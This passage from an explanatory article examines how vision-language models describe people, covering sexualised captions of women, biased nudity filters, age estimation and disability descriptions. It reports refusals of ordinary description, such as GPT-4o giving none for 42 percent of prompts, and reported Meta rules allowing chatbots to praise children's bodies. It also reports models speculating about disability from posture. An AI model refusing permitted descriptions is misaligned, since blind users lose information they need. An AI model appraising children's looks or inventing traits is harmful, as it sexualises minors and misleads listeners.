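T is a small number that magnifies the differences between captions. Training raises the probability of the right caption, which lowers the probability of the others.

Suppose "gorgeous" appears in 4 percent of captions for photographs of women and 0.5 percent of captions for photographs of men. If the batch has equal numbers of both, a caption with that word is eight times as likely to belong to a photograph of a woman. The encoders will then make fewer mistakes if they move all photographs of women, including passport photographs, slightly closer to "gorgeous".

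The same process can lead models to judge character from faces. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues studied 43 CLIP models and found evidence of the same biases that people show in their first impressions of faces.

Many chatbots that accept pictures, including the open LLaVA models, use a vision encoder from CLIP. Their language models also learned similar associations from internet text. When one of these chatbots captions a photograph of a woman, both the picture and the text it was trained on can make a remark on her looks more likely.

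### What older systems wrote about women

Schwemmer and colleagues gave Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, the official portraits of members of the US Congress who served from 2017 to 2019. Everyone in the portraits has the same job, wears business clothes and looks at the camera, so a fair system should produce similar labels for the women and the men.

Google's software attached about 5.3 labels for physical traits to a woman's portrait and 1.8 to a man's, after the researchers adjusted for age, race and political party. It attached 3 occupation labels to a woman's portrait and 4.7 to a man's. More than half of the women were labelled "hairstyle", but hardly any men were, even though the women were only 1.1 times as likely to have visible hair. According to Biometric Update's *For image recognition systems the world still looks like daddy knows best*, 19 of the top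 25 labels for women described their appearance.

Most of Google's labels were correct. Crowd-workers who looked at a separate sample of 9,250 pictures tweeted by members of Congress usually agreed with the labels. The software was biased in which true details it labelled. It labelled Senator Steve Daines "official", "businessperson" and "spokesperson", and Congresswoman Lucille Roybal-Allard "smiling", "black hair" and, wrongly, "television presenter".

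Amazon's and Microsoft's services showed similar patterns. Amazon's labelled some of the women "teen", "girl" or "kid", although nobody in the portraits was younger than 34. Microsoft's added "cake" and "kitchen" to portraits that contained neither.

These were labelling services from 2020, which produced lists of words. Wolfe and colleagues examined nine CLIP models, which are closer to the systems people use now. Psychologists have found that people attribute fewer emotions to women in sexualised pictures. The researchers first tested whether CLIP had the same bias, using photographs of ten white women who posed looking angry, sad, happy or neutral, once in a black shirt and once in a black bra. They compared prompts such as "angry woman" and "woman".

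For each photograph, they took its average cosine similarity to the prompts with an emotion and subtracted its average similarity to the prompts without one. Call the result s. The size of the bias is then:

d = (average s for women in shirts − average s for women in bras) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the photographs

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Seven of the nine models showed a significant bias for anger, with d as high as 1.37, and five showed one for sadness. There was no consistent effect for happiness. One larger model, ViT-L14, showed no significant effect for anger or sadness, and the first LLaVA model used this type of encoder.

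The bias also affected captions. The researchers used a CLIP-based program to write 1,000 captions for each photograph, and words for the woman's emotion appeared less than half as often when she was in a bra. When an angry woman was in a bra, fewer than one caption in 1,000 mentioned her anger. So a caption can objectify a woman just by leaving out her emotion. The experiment included no men, so it can't show whether captions would also omit a shirtless man's anger.

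A separate test did compare women with men, using 20 pictures each of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives. It measured whether the pictures were closer to phrases like "person to kiss" or to the names of the professions. Relative to the pictures of men, those of women were significantly closer to the sexual phrases in eight of nine models for business, seven for medicine and three for science. These associations make it easier for a model to remark on a woman's looks instead of her job, though they are only relative and don't mean that it would caption a surgeon "person to kiss".

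### When a filter mistakes a woman for pornography

Companies use other software to decide which pictures are too sexual to show, and some of it scores each picture for how "racy" it is. For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists tried such tools on hundreds of photographs. Microsoft's tool gave a picture of two women in underwear a score of 96 percent and a picture of two men in underwear 14 percent. It classified a National Cancer Institute picture of a breast examination as explicitly sexual with 82 percent confidence, and a picture of a pregnant belly as sexually suggestive with 90 percent confidence.

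One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then tested the tool on himself. Bare-chested in long trousers, he scored below 22 percent. His score rose to 97 percent when he put on a bra and was 99 percent when the bra was merely next to him, so the tool apparently treated the garment itself as sexual.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, suspected that straight men had labelled the training pictures, and that they might see a man working out as fit but a woman working out as racy. Her guess is plausible, but the companies did not publish who their labellers were. Microsoft's head of responsible AI said initial results did not suggest that the tool wrongly flagged women more often than men.

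The Guardian may have chosen vivid examples, but one study measured how often filters flag pictures of women and men. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three open NSFW ("not safe for work") filters on more than 22,000 pictures of people from two standard collections, Conceptual Captions and COCO. One filter flagged 18.5 percent of the Conceptual Captions pictures showing women and 0.7 percent of those showing men. In COCO, it flagged 5.1 percent of the pictures showing women and 0.8 percent of those showing men.

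The smaller gap is probably the better guide. Leu and colleagues counted every flag as a mistake, but Conceptual Captions was collected from the open web with looser selection, so some of its pictures of women may really be suggestive. The other two filters also flagged women more often than men, but usually by a much smaller margin. Heatmaps of the pixels that influenced the decisions often highlighted women's faces, in one case when the woman was next to a man wearing much less. One filter also wrongly flagged pictures of sausages and doughnuts.

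A developer may use one of these filters to clean training data, which removes ordinary pictures of women as well as pornography. At the worst of Leu's rates, a filter given 1,000 ordinary pictures of each sex would keep about 815 of women and 993 of men. An app may also filter photos before passing them to its model, in which case a blind woman who photographs herself for a breast examination gets a warning instead of a description.

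### More words, more stereotypes

Developers increasingly train models on captions that other models have written, because these are longer and mention more of the picture. Hirota and colleagues compared COCO's human captions with three such collections. GPT-4V wrote the captions in one of them, ShareGPT4V. These average 166 tokens, compared with 11 for COCO's, and cover 62 percent of the objects in a picture, compared with 43 percent for COCO's.

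The human-written caption for one picture describes a girl sitting at a table with sandwiches and milk. ShareGPT4V's caption describes her as "engrossed in her meal" in "a cozy kitchen", with her green shirt adding "a splash of color to the scene". It also presents a man in the background as evidence of a family meal. None of this sexualises her, but it illustrates how a longer caption leaves room for remarks nobody asked for.

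To measure stereotyping, the researchers trained one program to guess a person's gender from the generated captions, with words like "woman" hidden, and another to guess it from human-written ones. If the first program does better, the generated captions contain more clues to gender. ShareGPT4V scored 17.4 on this measure, compared with zero for COCO. About 21 percent of ShareGPT4V's captions also mentioned at least one object that wasn't there.

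More clues to gender don't always mean more bias, since a longer caption that correctly mentions a skirt and a handbag also makes gender easier to guess. The researchers didn't count remarks on looks. More worryingly, when they trained a captioning model on each collection, gender bias rose by an average of 31 percent and invented objects by 60 percent. The increases weren't uniform, and the stereotyping score for ShareGPT4V fell slightly.

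Hirota and colleagues recommend having people check generated captions for stereotypes. Checkers would also need to look for praise and irrelevant remarks about bodies, since a compliment to a woman in a photograph could easily pass a check for stereotypes.

### Do current models still do it?

After the first stages of training, developers tune their models on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. During tuning, a model learns to write "a person in a blue coat" even if the earlier data made "a gorgeous woman" more likely. Tuning changes what the model writes, but it doesn't necessarily remove what it learned before.

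Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested this with gender. They gave four open models more than 800 generated pictures of workers whose gender wasn't visible. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost always replied in gender-neutral terms. But when told to guess the person's gender, the models labelled between 88 and 97 percent of the hairdressers male, though 92 percent of American hairdressers are women.

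The researchers then measured whether the vectors for parts of each picture were closer to words like "mother" or words like "father" at each layer of the model. For some occupations, such as babysitter, the vectors inside the model were closer to the female words, but the model's answer was male. The female association was strongest in the middle layers and weakened before the output. Changing the workers' clothes from blue to pink weakened the male association.

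This bias towards assuming people are men is a different problem from commenting on women's looks, but it matters here because a model can answer an ordinary question politely and still have an association that appears when the question changes slightly. A model that never calls a stranger beautiful in a caption might do so when a user asks for "a more vivid version".

Recent tests mostly measure things like gender errors, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether models still remark more on women's looks. The closest test was by Roxo and colleagues, who asked two models to describe people in CelebA photographs in as much detail as possible, including their body type, but without subjective judgments. They collected 300 descriptions from Qwen2.5-VL and 1,000 from Llama 3.2. The 100 most common words in Qwen's descriptions included "slender" and "confident", but not "beautiful" or "attractive".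 Qwen rarely mentioned gender, whereas "woman" and "man" were among Llama's most common words.

The prompt forbade judgments, so this result shows what Qwen does when a user asks for restraint, not when they just write "describe this photo", as many users do. It is still encouraging, especially since CelebA's annotators had labelled many of these faces "Attractive".

In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested six open models and found that they identified men's and women's gender almost equally well in captions, with a gap of at most 1.7 percentage points. But when the researchers put a few example captions in the prompt, all of men or all of women, the models usually became worse at describing the other sex. In a test where models chose between "his" and "her", eight examples of women turned one model's strong bias towards men into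 an equally strong bias towards women. A shop that uses its old captions as a style guide for a model might similarly bring back remarks on women's looks that tuning had suppressed.

Small changes to the test pictures can also shift scores on such tests. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) reports that slightly blurring the backgrounds changed one model's bias score by 166 percent. The recent studies mostly use small open models, which may behave differently from the leading chatbots. Crude labels like those of 2020 are probably rarer in ordinary answers now, but a count of unrequested remarks about women and men in current models' captions would be much better evidence.

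### Children and teenagers

Some of the strongest evidence that web data sexualises girls comes from image generators. Wolfe and colleagues gave two of them neutral prompts that mentioned only a teenager's age and sex. For one generator and one age, a filter classed 73 percent of the pictures of girls as sexualised, while the figure for boys never passed 9 percent. Because such filters are biased against women, two researchers checked by hand 200 pictures generated from prompts about 18-year-olds. Their judgments agreed well with the filter's, which was, if anything, more lenient.

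Training data explains why a model might describe a child in sexualised terms, but a company can also permit it. In August 2025, Horwitz reported for Reuters on Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable behaviour for the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist. The document allowed chatbots "to describe a child in terms that evidence their attractiveness" and included "your youthful form is a work of art" as an approved example.

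BrainAI Pro's *Meta’s internal AI rules let chatbots use romantic language with minors* (2025) cites another example from the report, in which a chatbot praises the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The standards said chatbots should not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but as reported, that rule did not cover teenagers.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages, Meta removed them and called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", according to Slashdot's *Meta's AI Rules Have Let Bots Hold 'Sensual' Chats With Kids* (2025). At the end of August, Meta announced it would block its chatbots from romantic conversations with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). In September, the Office of Senator Markey asked in its *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*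 (2025) how Meta had produced and approved the document and how examples got into it.

The standards were for conversations, but the same rule would be just as wrong for captions. It was a mistake to allow admiration of a child's body as long as it wasn't sexual, because there is no clear point at which it becomes sexual, and a model trained on examples close to the limit will sometimes go past it.

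A better rule for anyone under 18 is that a model should never sexualise them or judge how attractive they are, whoever asks and whatever reason they give. Descriptions of adults need more case-by-case judgement, because leaving out an opinion or a detail can disadvantage a blind user. But it is hard to find a legitimate purpose for describing a child that a description of visible features wouldn't serve. If a parent wants to know how a school photograph came out, the model can tell them that the boy's eyes are open, his collar is crooked and he is grinning. For a catalogue, it can describe a jacket as loose in the shoulders.

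Exceptions would also depend on claims that the model can't check, since anyone can say they are the child's mother, a doctor or a casting agent. A rule without exceptions gives people no reason to lie, and is easier to train and test.

The main objection to avoiding judgments of people's looks is that it seems cold. If a grandmother asks whether the baby in the picture is beautiful, a model that lectures her about appraisals has badly misinterpreted her question. It can say, "She has a huge smile and two new teeth, and she's reaching for the camera." That gives her something to enjoy without ranking the baby's looks.

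An absolute rule can also do harm if a company uses it to block pictures. Two of the three filters that Leu and colleagues tested flagged pictures of children more often than pictures of any other age group, and one flagged 9 percent of them. Many of the flagged pictures showed babies in nappies or without clothes. If an app blocked every such picture, a blind father couldn't get a description of his child's first swim. The rule should therefore restrict the model's words instead, and should allow "a baby in a nappy sits on a towel, chewing a wooden ring". The exception is a sexual image of a child, which a model should refuse to describe at all. If someone in a photograph could plausibly be under 18, the model should treat them as if they were.

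### Plain words for nudity and revealing clothes

When a picture shows a naked adult, a model that doesn't mention the nudity can be as unhelpful as one that sexualises the person. A blind person needs to know about the nudity, if only to decide whether to open the picture at work. The model can describe plainly what is covered and what isn't, in words a doctor or a tailor might use.

| Picture | Sexualised description | Plain description |
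|---|---|---|
| Lingerie advert | "A sultry beauty flaunts her curves in black lace." | "A woman stands with one hand on her hip, in a black lace bra with thin straps and matching high-waisted briefs." |
| Painting of a nude | "A naked temptress invites you closer." | "A nude woman lies on her side on a red couch, her head propped on one hand. Her breasts are bare." |
| Wedding guest | "Her plunging dress shows off her cleavage." | "She is laughing, in a green dress with a deep V-neck." |
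| Man at a gym | "A hunk shows off his rippling abs." | "A shirtless man with a muscular build lifts a barbell." |
| Unexpected nude photo | "A well-endowed man puts himself on display." | "This is a nude photograph of a man. His genitals are visible." |

The plain versions mostly use neutral verbs like "stands" and "lies", and they mention nudity only once. A description should also include any visible expression or activity, since Wolfe and colleagues found that captions tend to omit these when a woman is partly undressed. A quick check is whether the caption would still mention the chest of a man in the same clothes and pose.

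Lingerie advertising is difficult because the picture is often meant to be sexy. A shopper mainly needs to know about the cut, the fabric, the fit and the build of the woman wearing it, so a shop's alt text can leave out the mood. But a student writing about advertising may ask how the advertiser uses the picture to sell the bra. A vision-language model could answer, "The advert is staged to look seductive, with low light, an unmade bed and a direct look at the camera." Unlike "She looks seductive", this attributes the sexual tone to the advertiser's choices rather than to a woman who was doing a job.

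An art nude also has an intended effect, and a description that mentions only the couch would leave out the subject. Leu and colleagues worry that filters which react to women's faces will suppress artists' work, and a filter in front of a describing model could similarly keep that work from blind visitors to a museum's website. The model should say that a figure is nude as readily as it says that the work is a painting. It can also report that critics have found a painting erotic, if that is in the accompanying text. A photograph of a living person needs slightly more care than a painting of Venus, because the person can be recognised and may meet the listener, but someone who posed for an exhibition presumably expected visitors to see her body.

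The hardest request may come from a blind user who uploads a picture of a woman and asks, "How revealing is it?" "Revealing" depends on who is looking, and as the researcher Abeba Birhane told The Guardian, there is no "single uncontested definition of raciness". The model can describe what the clothes cover: "The dress ends at mid-thigh and has an open back. Her shoulders are bare, and the neckline covers her chest." The user can then decide whether the dress is revealing for a particular occasion, such as a beach party or a funeral.

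If the picture is of the user, the model can be more direct and mention an undone button or a visible bra. If it is of someone else, the model can still reasonably mention these details when the user asks about the clothes, because a sighted person would see them. A blind man who has received an intimate picture from his girlfriend has a strong claim to a full description, including her body, and the model can give one in plain terms. But if he asks for an erotic account of a colleague's holiday photograph, the model should decline. The woman only posted a picture of herself at the beach, and sighted colleagues don't get sexual writing about her when they look at it.

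## How well can a model guess age, and how should it state it?

Someone who asks a model how old a woman in a photograph is may want her true age when the picture was taken. The photograph shows only her apparent age, which is how old viewers would take her to be. Her life stage is a broader category, such as "child", "adult" or "older adult". The limits of these categories are partly set by convention, so one writer may start "older adult" at 60 and another at 70.

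A blind man who wants to picture his new neighbour mostly needs her apparent age, because that is what other neighbours see. Rules that protect children depend on true age, since a 15-year-old is a child however old she looks. Researchers mostly test models against true age, so they can mark a model wrong for giving the answer every sighted viewer would give.

### How large are the errors?

The usual measure is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average number of years by which the estimates miss:

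MAE = (|estimate 1 − age 1| + … + |estimate N − age N|) ÷ N

If a model guesses 30 for a 25-year-old and 58 for a 61-year-old, its errors are 5 and 3 years, so its mean absolute error (MAE) is 4 years. MAE ignores the direction of each error, so guesses that are too high don't cancel out guesses that are too low.

In *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery* (February 2026), Ren, Shen and colleagues asked 12 general-purpose models to estimate the ages of people in 1,100 photographs from eight collections. Their estimates were off by 5.65 years on average. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did best, with an average error of 4.32 years, compared with 5.21 for GPT-5.2 and 5.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

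Newer models may do better, but progress on this task seems slow. In *VLAgeBench*, Sajib, Morol and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on one of the same collections and measured an MAE of 4.93 years. GPT-5.2 scored 4.94 on Ren's sample of that collection. The two teams used different samples, and Ren's had only 100 pictures, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. A face may also not contain enough evidence for a much better guess, because people age at different rates.

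Accuracy depends heavily on the person's age. The best models in Ren's test were off by less than 3 years for people aged 20 to 34, but by 5 to 10 years for children under 5 and people over 65. Ren and colleagues suspect this is because babies and old people appear less often in the training data. A five-year error hardly matters when describing a man of 80, but it would lead a model to describe a toddler as a schoolchild.

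Companies sell dedicated age estimators, programs that do nothing else, to websites and shops that must check customers' ages. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a permanent test of these programs, open to any developer. NIST reports that the best mean absolute error (MAE) on the same set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a report that NIST keeps updating, gives separate results for people aged 18 to 24. By August 2025, 31 of the 33 estimators had an MAE between 2.2 and 4.1 years for this age group on photographs from immigration offices.

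These figures look better than those for general models, but the photographs were easier and the people were at an age that software judges well. Ren's team tested 22 dedicated estimators that anyone can download, and only one, MiVOLO, matched the general models. The commercial products in NIST's test may be much more accurate than the free ones, but neither study compares them directly with general models.

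Poor photographs make the errors larger. One company's estimator was off by 3.4 years on the immigration office pictures and by 5.6 on webcam pictures from border crossings, where people face the camera less squarely. Photographs that blind users take can be even worse, since several of the Be My AI users whom Xie and colleagues interviewed had trouble aiming the camera.

### Differences by sex and skin tone

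Estimators usually do worse on women. For good photographs of people aged 14 to 30, *FATE*, a set of conference slides (Hanaoka, 2025), gives a mean absolute error of 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe and 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. Makeup might explain part of the difference between the sexes, but NIST's evaluation doesn't measure its effect.

Neither of the two large tests reports results by skin tone. NIST groups people by region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. Hanaoka and colleagues explain that recovering skin tone from photographs is technically problematic, and that face software should be expected to respond to many other features, such as cheekbones and eyebrows. Ren's team didn't compare groups by gender, ethnicity or skin tone. The gap between East African and Eastern European faces is a reason to suspect that dark-skinned people get worse estimates, but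 it could also come from differences in face shape or from having fewer East African faces in the training data.

The gaps have been narrowing among dedicated estimators. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that one estimator submitted in February 2026 had an error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest yet for that group. By May, errors and demographic differences were both falling among the newest entries, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. There is still no single best estimator, because the ranking changes with the ages, groups and image resolution that matter to the buyer (Singal, 2026, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*).

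### When a model remembers an age

A general model can also give an age without judging the face. Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026), in *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, showed the open model Gemma 3 a photograph of the actor Will Smith at 32, and it answered 50. The model had apparently recognised him and given roughly his age when its training data ended. It still answered 50 when heavy visual noise covered the picture, while noise changed its estimate for an unknown person from 25 to 60.

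This "identity shortcut" may also affect strangers. The researchers collected 200 pictures from videos that appeared after the models were trained, then examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. The activations resembled those for recognised celebrities for about 18 percent of the pictures in Qwen 3.5 and 11 percent in Gemma 4. The models seem to have mistaken some of these people for celebrities.

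Telling the models to ignore who the person was made no difference. Shifting the activations before the model answered reduced the errors of five open models by an average of 10.8 percent. The method calculates the average difference between the activations for recognised and unrecognised people, then uses it to move the activations towards the unrecognised pattern. Someone using a commercial chatbot can't apply the method, because it requires access to the activations.

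These results suggest that recognizing a person can still influence a model's estimate of their age, even if the model is trained never to name people. Recognition could also make the model's explanation misleading, since a model that answers "about 50, judging by the lines on his forehead" may have got the number from memory and added the reason afterwards.

### What a six-year error does to an answer

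For example, suppose a model's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 6 years. Its MAE would be about 4.8 years, worse than the best model in Ren's test but better than the average one.

The model places a 35-year-old in the right decade if its estimate is at least 30 and below 40, which means that the error must be smaller than 5 years. It takes a 20-year-old for a minor if its estimate is more than 2 years too low. If Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations, then:

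P(35-year-old placed in the thirties) = Φ(5/6) − Φ(−5/6) ≈ 60%

P(20-year-old taken for under 18) = Φ(−2/6) ≈ 37%

The same calculation works for other ages and other ways of answering. In this table, "child" means under 18 and "older adult" means 65 or over.

| How often the answer is right | Person of 20 | Person of 35 | Person of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact age | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Decade, such as "in her thirties" | 45% | 60% | 45% |
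| Estimate give or take ten years | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Life stage | 63% | More than 99% | 80% |

If a model gives an exact age, it is nearly always wrong, though often not by much. If it names a decade, it is wrong more often than not about people who have just turned 30, 40 or another round number. To be right nine times out of ten, it needs to give a range of about twenty years.

Life-stage words are very reliable for someone of 35 but quite unreliable for someone of 20, who is close to the boundary between teenager and adult. A model could therefore choose its words based on how close its estimate is to a boundary. It could call someone who looks 40 "a man", but "a teenager or young adult" is more honest for someone who looks 19.

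Real errors don't follow a normal distribution. In Sajib's test, GPT-4o guessed within five years of the true age for 66 percent of the faces. With a normal distribution of the same spread, that figure would be less than 60 percent, so the model must make more small errors than a normal distribution would produce, along with a few very large ones. It also guessed too young, by 1.4 years on average in one collection and 3.3 in the other. A model with that tendency would mistake even more 20-year-olds for minors than the model in the example.

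### "An old woman" or "a woman with grey hair"?

Two of the 14 people in Xie's study had complaints about age. One mother reported that Be My AI had overestimated her daughter's age by one year, which is an excellent guess by the standards of any of these tests. She noticed the error because she knew her daughter's age, but a user can't check a stranger's age that way.

The other participant objected that the app had called someone "an old woman" only because of grey hair. It is hard to know whether that was the reason, since the model had the whole picture and may have used the face as well. She proposed that the app describe "a woman with grey hair, instead of an older woman".

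Her wording is a feature statement, so it is still true if the woman turns out to be 45. It also avoids the word "old", which many people take as an insult.

But the listener then has to work out the rest from fewer cues than the describer had, as Hanley and colleagues pointed out about visible features in general. A listener who has never seen a face may know that grey hair goes with age but not how often it appears at 40. If the woman had dyed her hair brown, the describer would have to find another cue or leave her age out.

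Listing more cues gives the listener more information, but it can be less kind than an estimate. Most people would probably rather be described as "about 70" than as "a woman with deep wrinkles, thin lips and loose skin on her neck". For children, describing cues instead of life stage soon becomes absurd, as when "a toddler" becomes "a short person with a round face and small hands".

The participant's proposal therefore works best in captions that nobody requested, when one visible feature gives a fair impression of the person, but it works badly as a reply to a direct question. If a blind man asks how old his new neighbour looks, "she has grey hair" evades the question, while "She looks about 60, with short grey hair and lines around her eyes" answers it and gives him some of the evidence.

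### Estimates that nobody hears

A model should never sexualise minors or judge their looks, and it can't apply this stricter rule to children without some idea of who is a child. A ban on estimating age, which a company might adopt to avoid offending people, would conflict with that rule.

The company can resolve this by having the model estimate age without stating it. Before the model answers, it or another program can estimate whether anyone in the picture might be under 18. This estimate determines which rules apply, but isn't shown to the user. For example, if someone asks for a flattering caption for a picture of a girl who looks 16, the model can write "She is laughing and holding up a silver medal" without mentioning her age.

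A simple cut-off at 18 would miss many children. The general models in Ren's test mistook between 16 and 29 percent of minors for adults. They mistook at most 4 percent of adults for minors, probably because most of the adults were well past 18. This doesn't mean the models are good at judging 20-year-olds.

Some shops handle the same problem by asking for proof of age from any customer who looks younger than 25. NIST measures how often an age estimator would let a minor through under such a policy. For 17-year-olds, Hanaoka's team found rates from 2 percent for the best estimator to 52 percent for the worst. The rates also varied by group. One estimator judged 46 percent of 17-year-old women born in East Africa to be 25 or over, compared with 3 percent of 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe. The same safety margin may therefore protect some groups of minors much less than others.

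The illustrative model with the six-year error would put about 9 percent of 17-year-olds at 25 or over, compared with 43 percent at 18 or over. But a threshold of 25 would also treat 80 percent of 20-year-olds and 20 percent of 30-year-olds as possible minors. In a shop, this would annoy many customers. In a description, it does little harm as long as the stricter rule affects only appraisals and sexualised wording. If the model treats a 22-year-old woman as a possible minor, it leaves out any remark about her looks but still describes her hair, clothes and build. If the rule barred any description of a possible minor, the same threshold would leave blind users without descriptions of most students at a university.

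The model should probably estimate age as a number internally, even if it states only a broad category. Four of the dedicated programs in Ren's test could choose only from eight or nine age bands, and they were off by 15 years on average, although they may have been weak for other reasons. NIST also found that programs built to judge directly whether a person was over an age limit did no better than programs that estimated an age and compared it with the limit.

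Surrounding text can be better evidence than a face. If a post mentions a seventh birthday, the model should apply the rules for children even if the picture is too blurred to judge. It shouldn't relax those rules just because a user says the person pictured is 19.

A model can reveal its age estimate without stating it. If it comments on some people's looks but declines for others because they "may be under 18", a 24-year-old woman who gets that refusal learns that the model estimated her age as near or below 18. The model reveals less if it describes what is visible and doesn't explain which rule it followed.

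### Four ways to answer

A company could let its model guess an exact age, give an age range and cite the visible cues behind it, use only life-stage words, or refuse. Each option suits some requests better than others.

An exact guess is short and easy to remember, but it sounds more certain than it is. OpenAI reported in 2023 that early testers of Be My AI complained about basic errors delivered with "misleading matter-of-fact confidence". A single number makes most sense when the user asks for one and knows it is a guess. For example, if a woman who wants to look her age at work asks how old she looks in her new makeup, "about 43, though I could easily be ten years out" would be more useful to her than "middle-aged".

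For most questions about a stranger's age, it is better to give a range with a visible cue or two. "She looks somewhere in her fifties or sixties, with grey hair" is usually right and shows the listener what sort of evidence the estimate is based on. But it takes longer to hear, and giving this much detail for each person in a caption for a group of eight would obscure everything else. The model should leave out a cue if mentioning it would be unkind or if the estimate is clear without it.

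Life-stage words suit captions better than numeric ages, and museums already use them this way. "Two children and an older man are building a sandcastle" explains the scene in a few words. But a listener who hears "an adult" can't tell whether a new colleague is nearer 25 or 60, so a model that could say nothing more specific would fail many people who ask.

A model that refuses every question about age spares the photographed person a wrong guess, but the burden falls mostly on blind users, who can still guess from worse evidence, such as a name or a style of dress. The case for refusing is stronger when someone wants to sort people by age in bulk, such as an employer with a thousand applicants' photographs.

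A model should also refuse to confirm that a young-looking stranger is an adult. If a man asks whether the girl in a photograph is over 18, the answer "she looks about 20" could reassure him when he ought to have doubts. The model should tell him that a photograph can't establish her age, and that he should assume she is a minor unless he has reliable proof otherwise.

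## How should a model describe body size, disability and visible difference?

Before OpenAI released GPT-4V, testers showed an early version a picture of a woman and asked it to advise her, without naming a topic. Its answer focused on body weight and body positivity. Everyone pictured in OpenAI's report on the model is synthetic, but a real woman who uploads her own photo could get a similar reply.

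### Why a kind remark can be a mistake

When a woman asks whether her jacket suits a job interview and a model tells her to love her body, the reply may be kindly worded, but it brings up her size first and doesn't answer her question. It also assumes that she worries about her weight. A photograph rarely shows that kind of worry, so the model has made an ungrounded inference.

One way to check such a reply is to ask whether the model would have given it to a thin woman in the same jacket. If it would have talked to her about the jacket instead, it has treated the first woman's body as a problem to address before anything else.

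The refusals that OpenAI added before launch prevent the remark about weight, but they also prevent any advice about the jacket. The model could instead ask what the user wants advice about.

Disabled people often get a similar kind of praise. A caption that calls a disabled man inspiring for working at a computer implies that viewers should have expected less of him.

### Reading a disability into a posture

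In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) measured how models' descriptions of a person change when the prompt says the person may be disabled. They used 200 synthetic pictures of people at work or doing everyday things like cooking and sport. Fifteen models answered the prompt "Describe the person in the image", then nine versions of it that added "considering they may have" a disability, ranging from vision impairments to mental health disorders. This produced 1,800 pairs of descriptions for each model.

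Another language model compared the texts in each pair, without seeing the picture, and looked for three problems in the second text:

- Interpretation: it speculates about the person's abilities, feelings or limitations.
- Stereotype: it calls the person brave or inspiring because of the disability.
- Framing: it pities the person or reduces them to the disability, with phrases like "suffers from".

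It also recorded when a model gave no meaningful description. The last column of the table shows the interpretation rate after the researchers told the models to be factual and neutral and to avoid assumptions.

| Model | Interpretation | Stereotype | Framing | No description | Interpretation after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 4% |
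| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Grok 4 | 37% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 0% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94% | Under 1% | 1% | Under 1% | 32% |
| Aya Vision (open version) | 75% | 10% | 14% | 12% | 12% |

Most models rarely called anyone brave or pitiable, but they speculated a lot. GPT-4o looks much better than the rest partly because it often gave no description. Models also speculated more about men than about women, and more about white people than about Black people.

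In the examples, models treated ordinary photographs as evidence of disability. Gemma 3 described a man in a dark suit standing with crossed arms in front of a historic building. When told that he might have impaired vision, it interpreted his steady stance and focused gaze as signs of "heightened spatial awareness". Grok 4 described a young woman reading in a library in 94 words. When told that she might have a mental health disorder, it wrote 929 words, suggesting that her concentration could be a sign of ADHD and her neat stack of books a sign of compulsive behaviour. One small model wrote that a man holding a coffee cup had a speech impediment, "as evidenced by his slurred speech", which a photograph cannot show.

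A prompt that mentions blindness makes words about blindness more likely. Nothing in the picture corresponds to those words, so the model attaches them to visible details such as a stance or a pair of glasses. Panda and colleagues suspect that associations learned from text override the visual evidence in this way, though they didn't examine the models' internals to check.

A posture could be evidence of a disability only if disabled people adopted it more or less often than others:

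odds of disability given the posture = odds of disability before seeing it × P(posture | disability) ÷ P(posture | no disability)

People with impaired vision presumably cross their arms about as often as anyone else, so a viewer can't infer anything about the man's sight from his crossed arms.

The prompt partly encourages the mistake, since a person asked to describe a man "considering" that he may be blind might also look for signs of blindness. The percentages therefore don't measure how often models speculate in ordinary captions. They also don't show how models describe a visible wheelchair, because the disability was mentioned only in the prompt.

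People sometimes tell a model that someone in a photograph has a disability. A mother might mention that her son is autistic when she asks about his class photograph. If he is standing at the edge of the group with his hands over his ears, the model should tell her that, but it should not add that he is overwhelmed or coping bravely.

Two people checked 120 of the descriptions, all from prompts about impaired vision. The labels they agreed on for interpretation matched the judging model's labels 90 percent of the time. The paper's abstract mentions annotators with lived experience of disability, but the paper describes the two checkers only as someone who had worked with accessibility technologies and a sighted language researcher. Disabled readers might have objected to different phrases.

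Telling a model to be factual is an easy and effective remedy, although GPT-4o still gave no description about 41 percent of the time. The researchers also retrained two small models to prefer the neutral description whenever the judge had flagged the other one. This reduced speculation further. But the preferred descriptions came from a prompt that never mentioned disability, so a model trained on enough of them might learn to omit disability even when it is visible and relevant.

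### How models have described fat people

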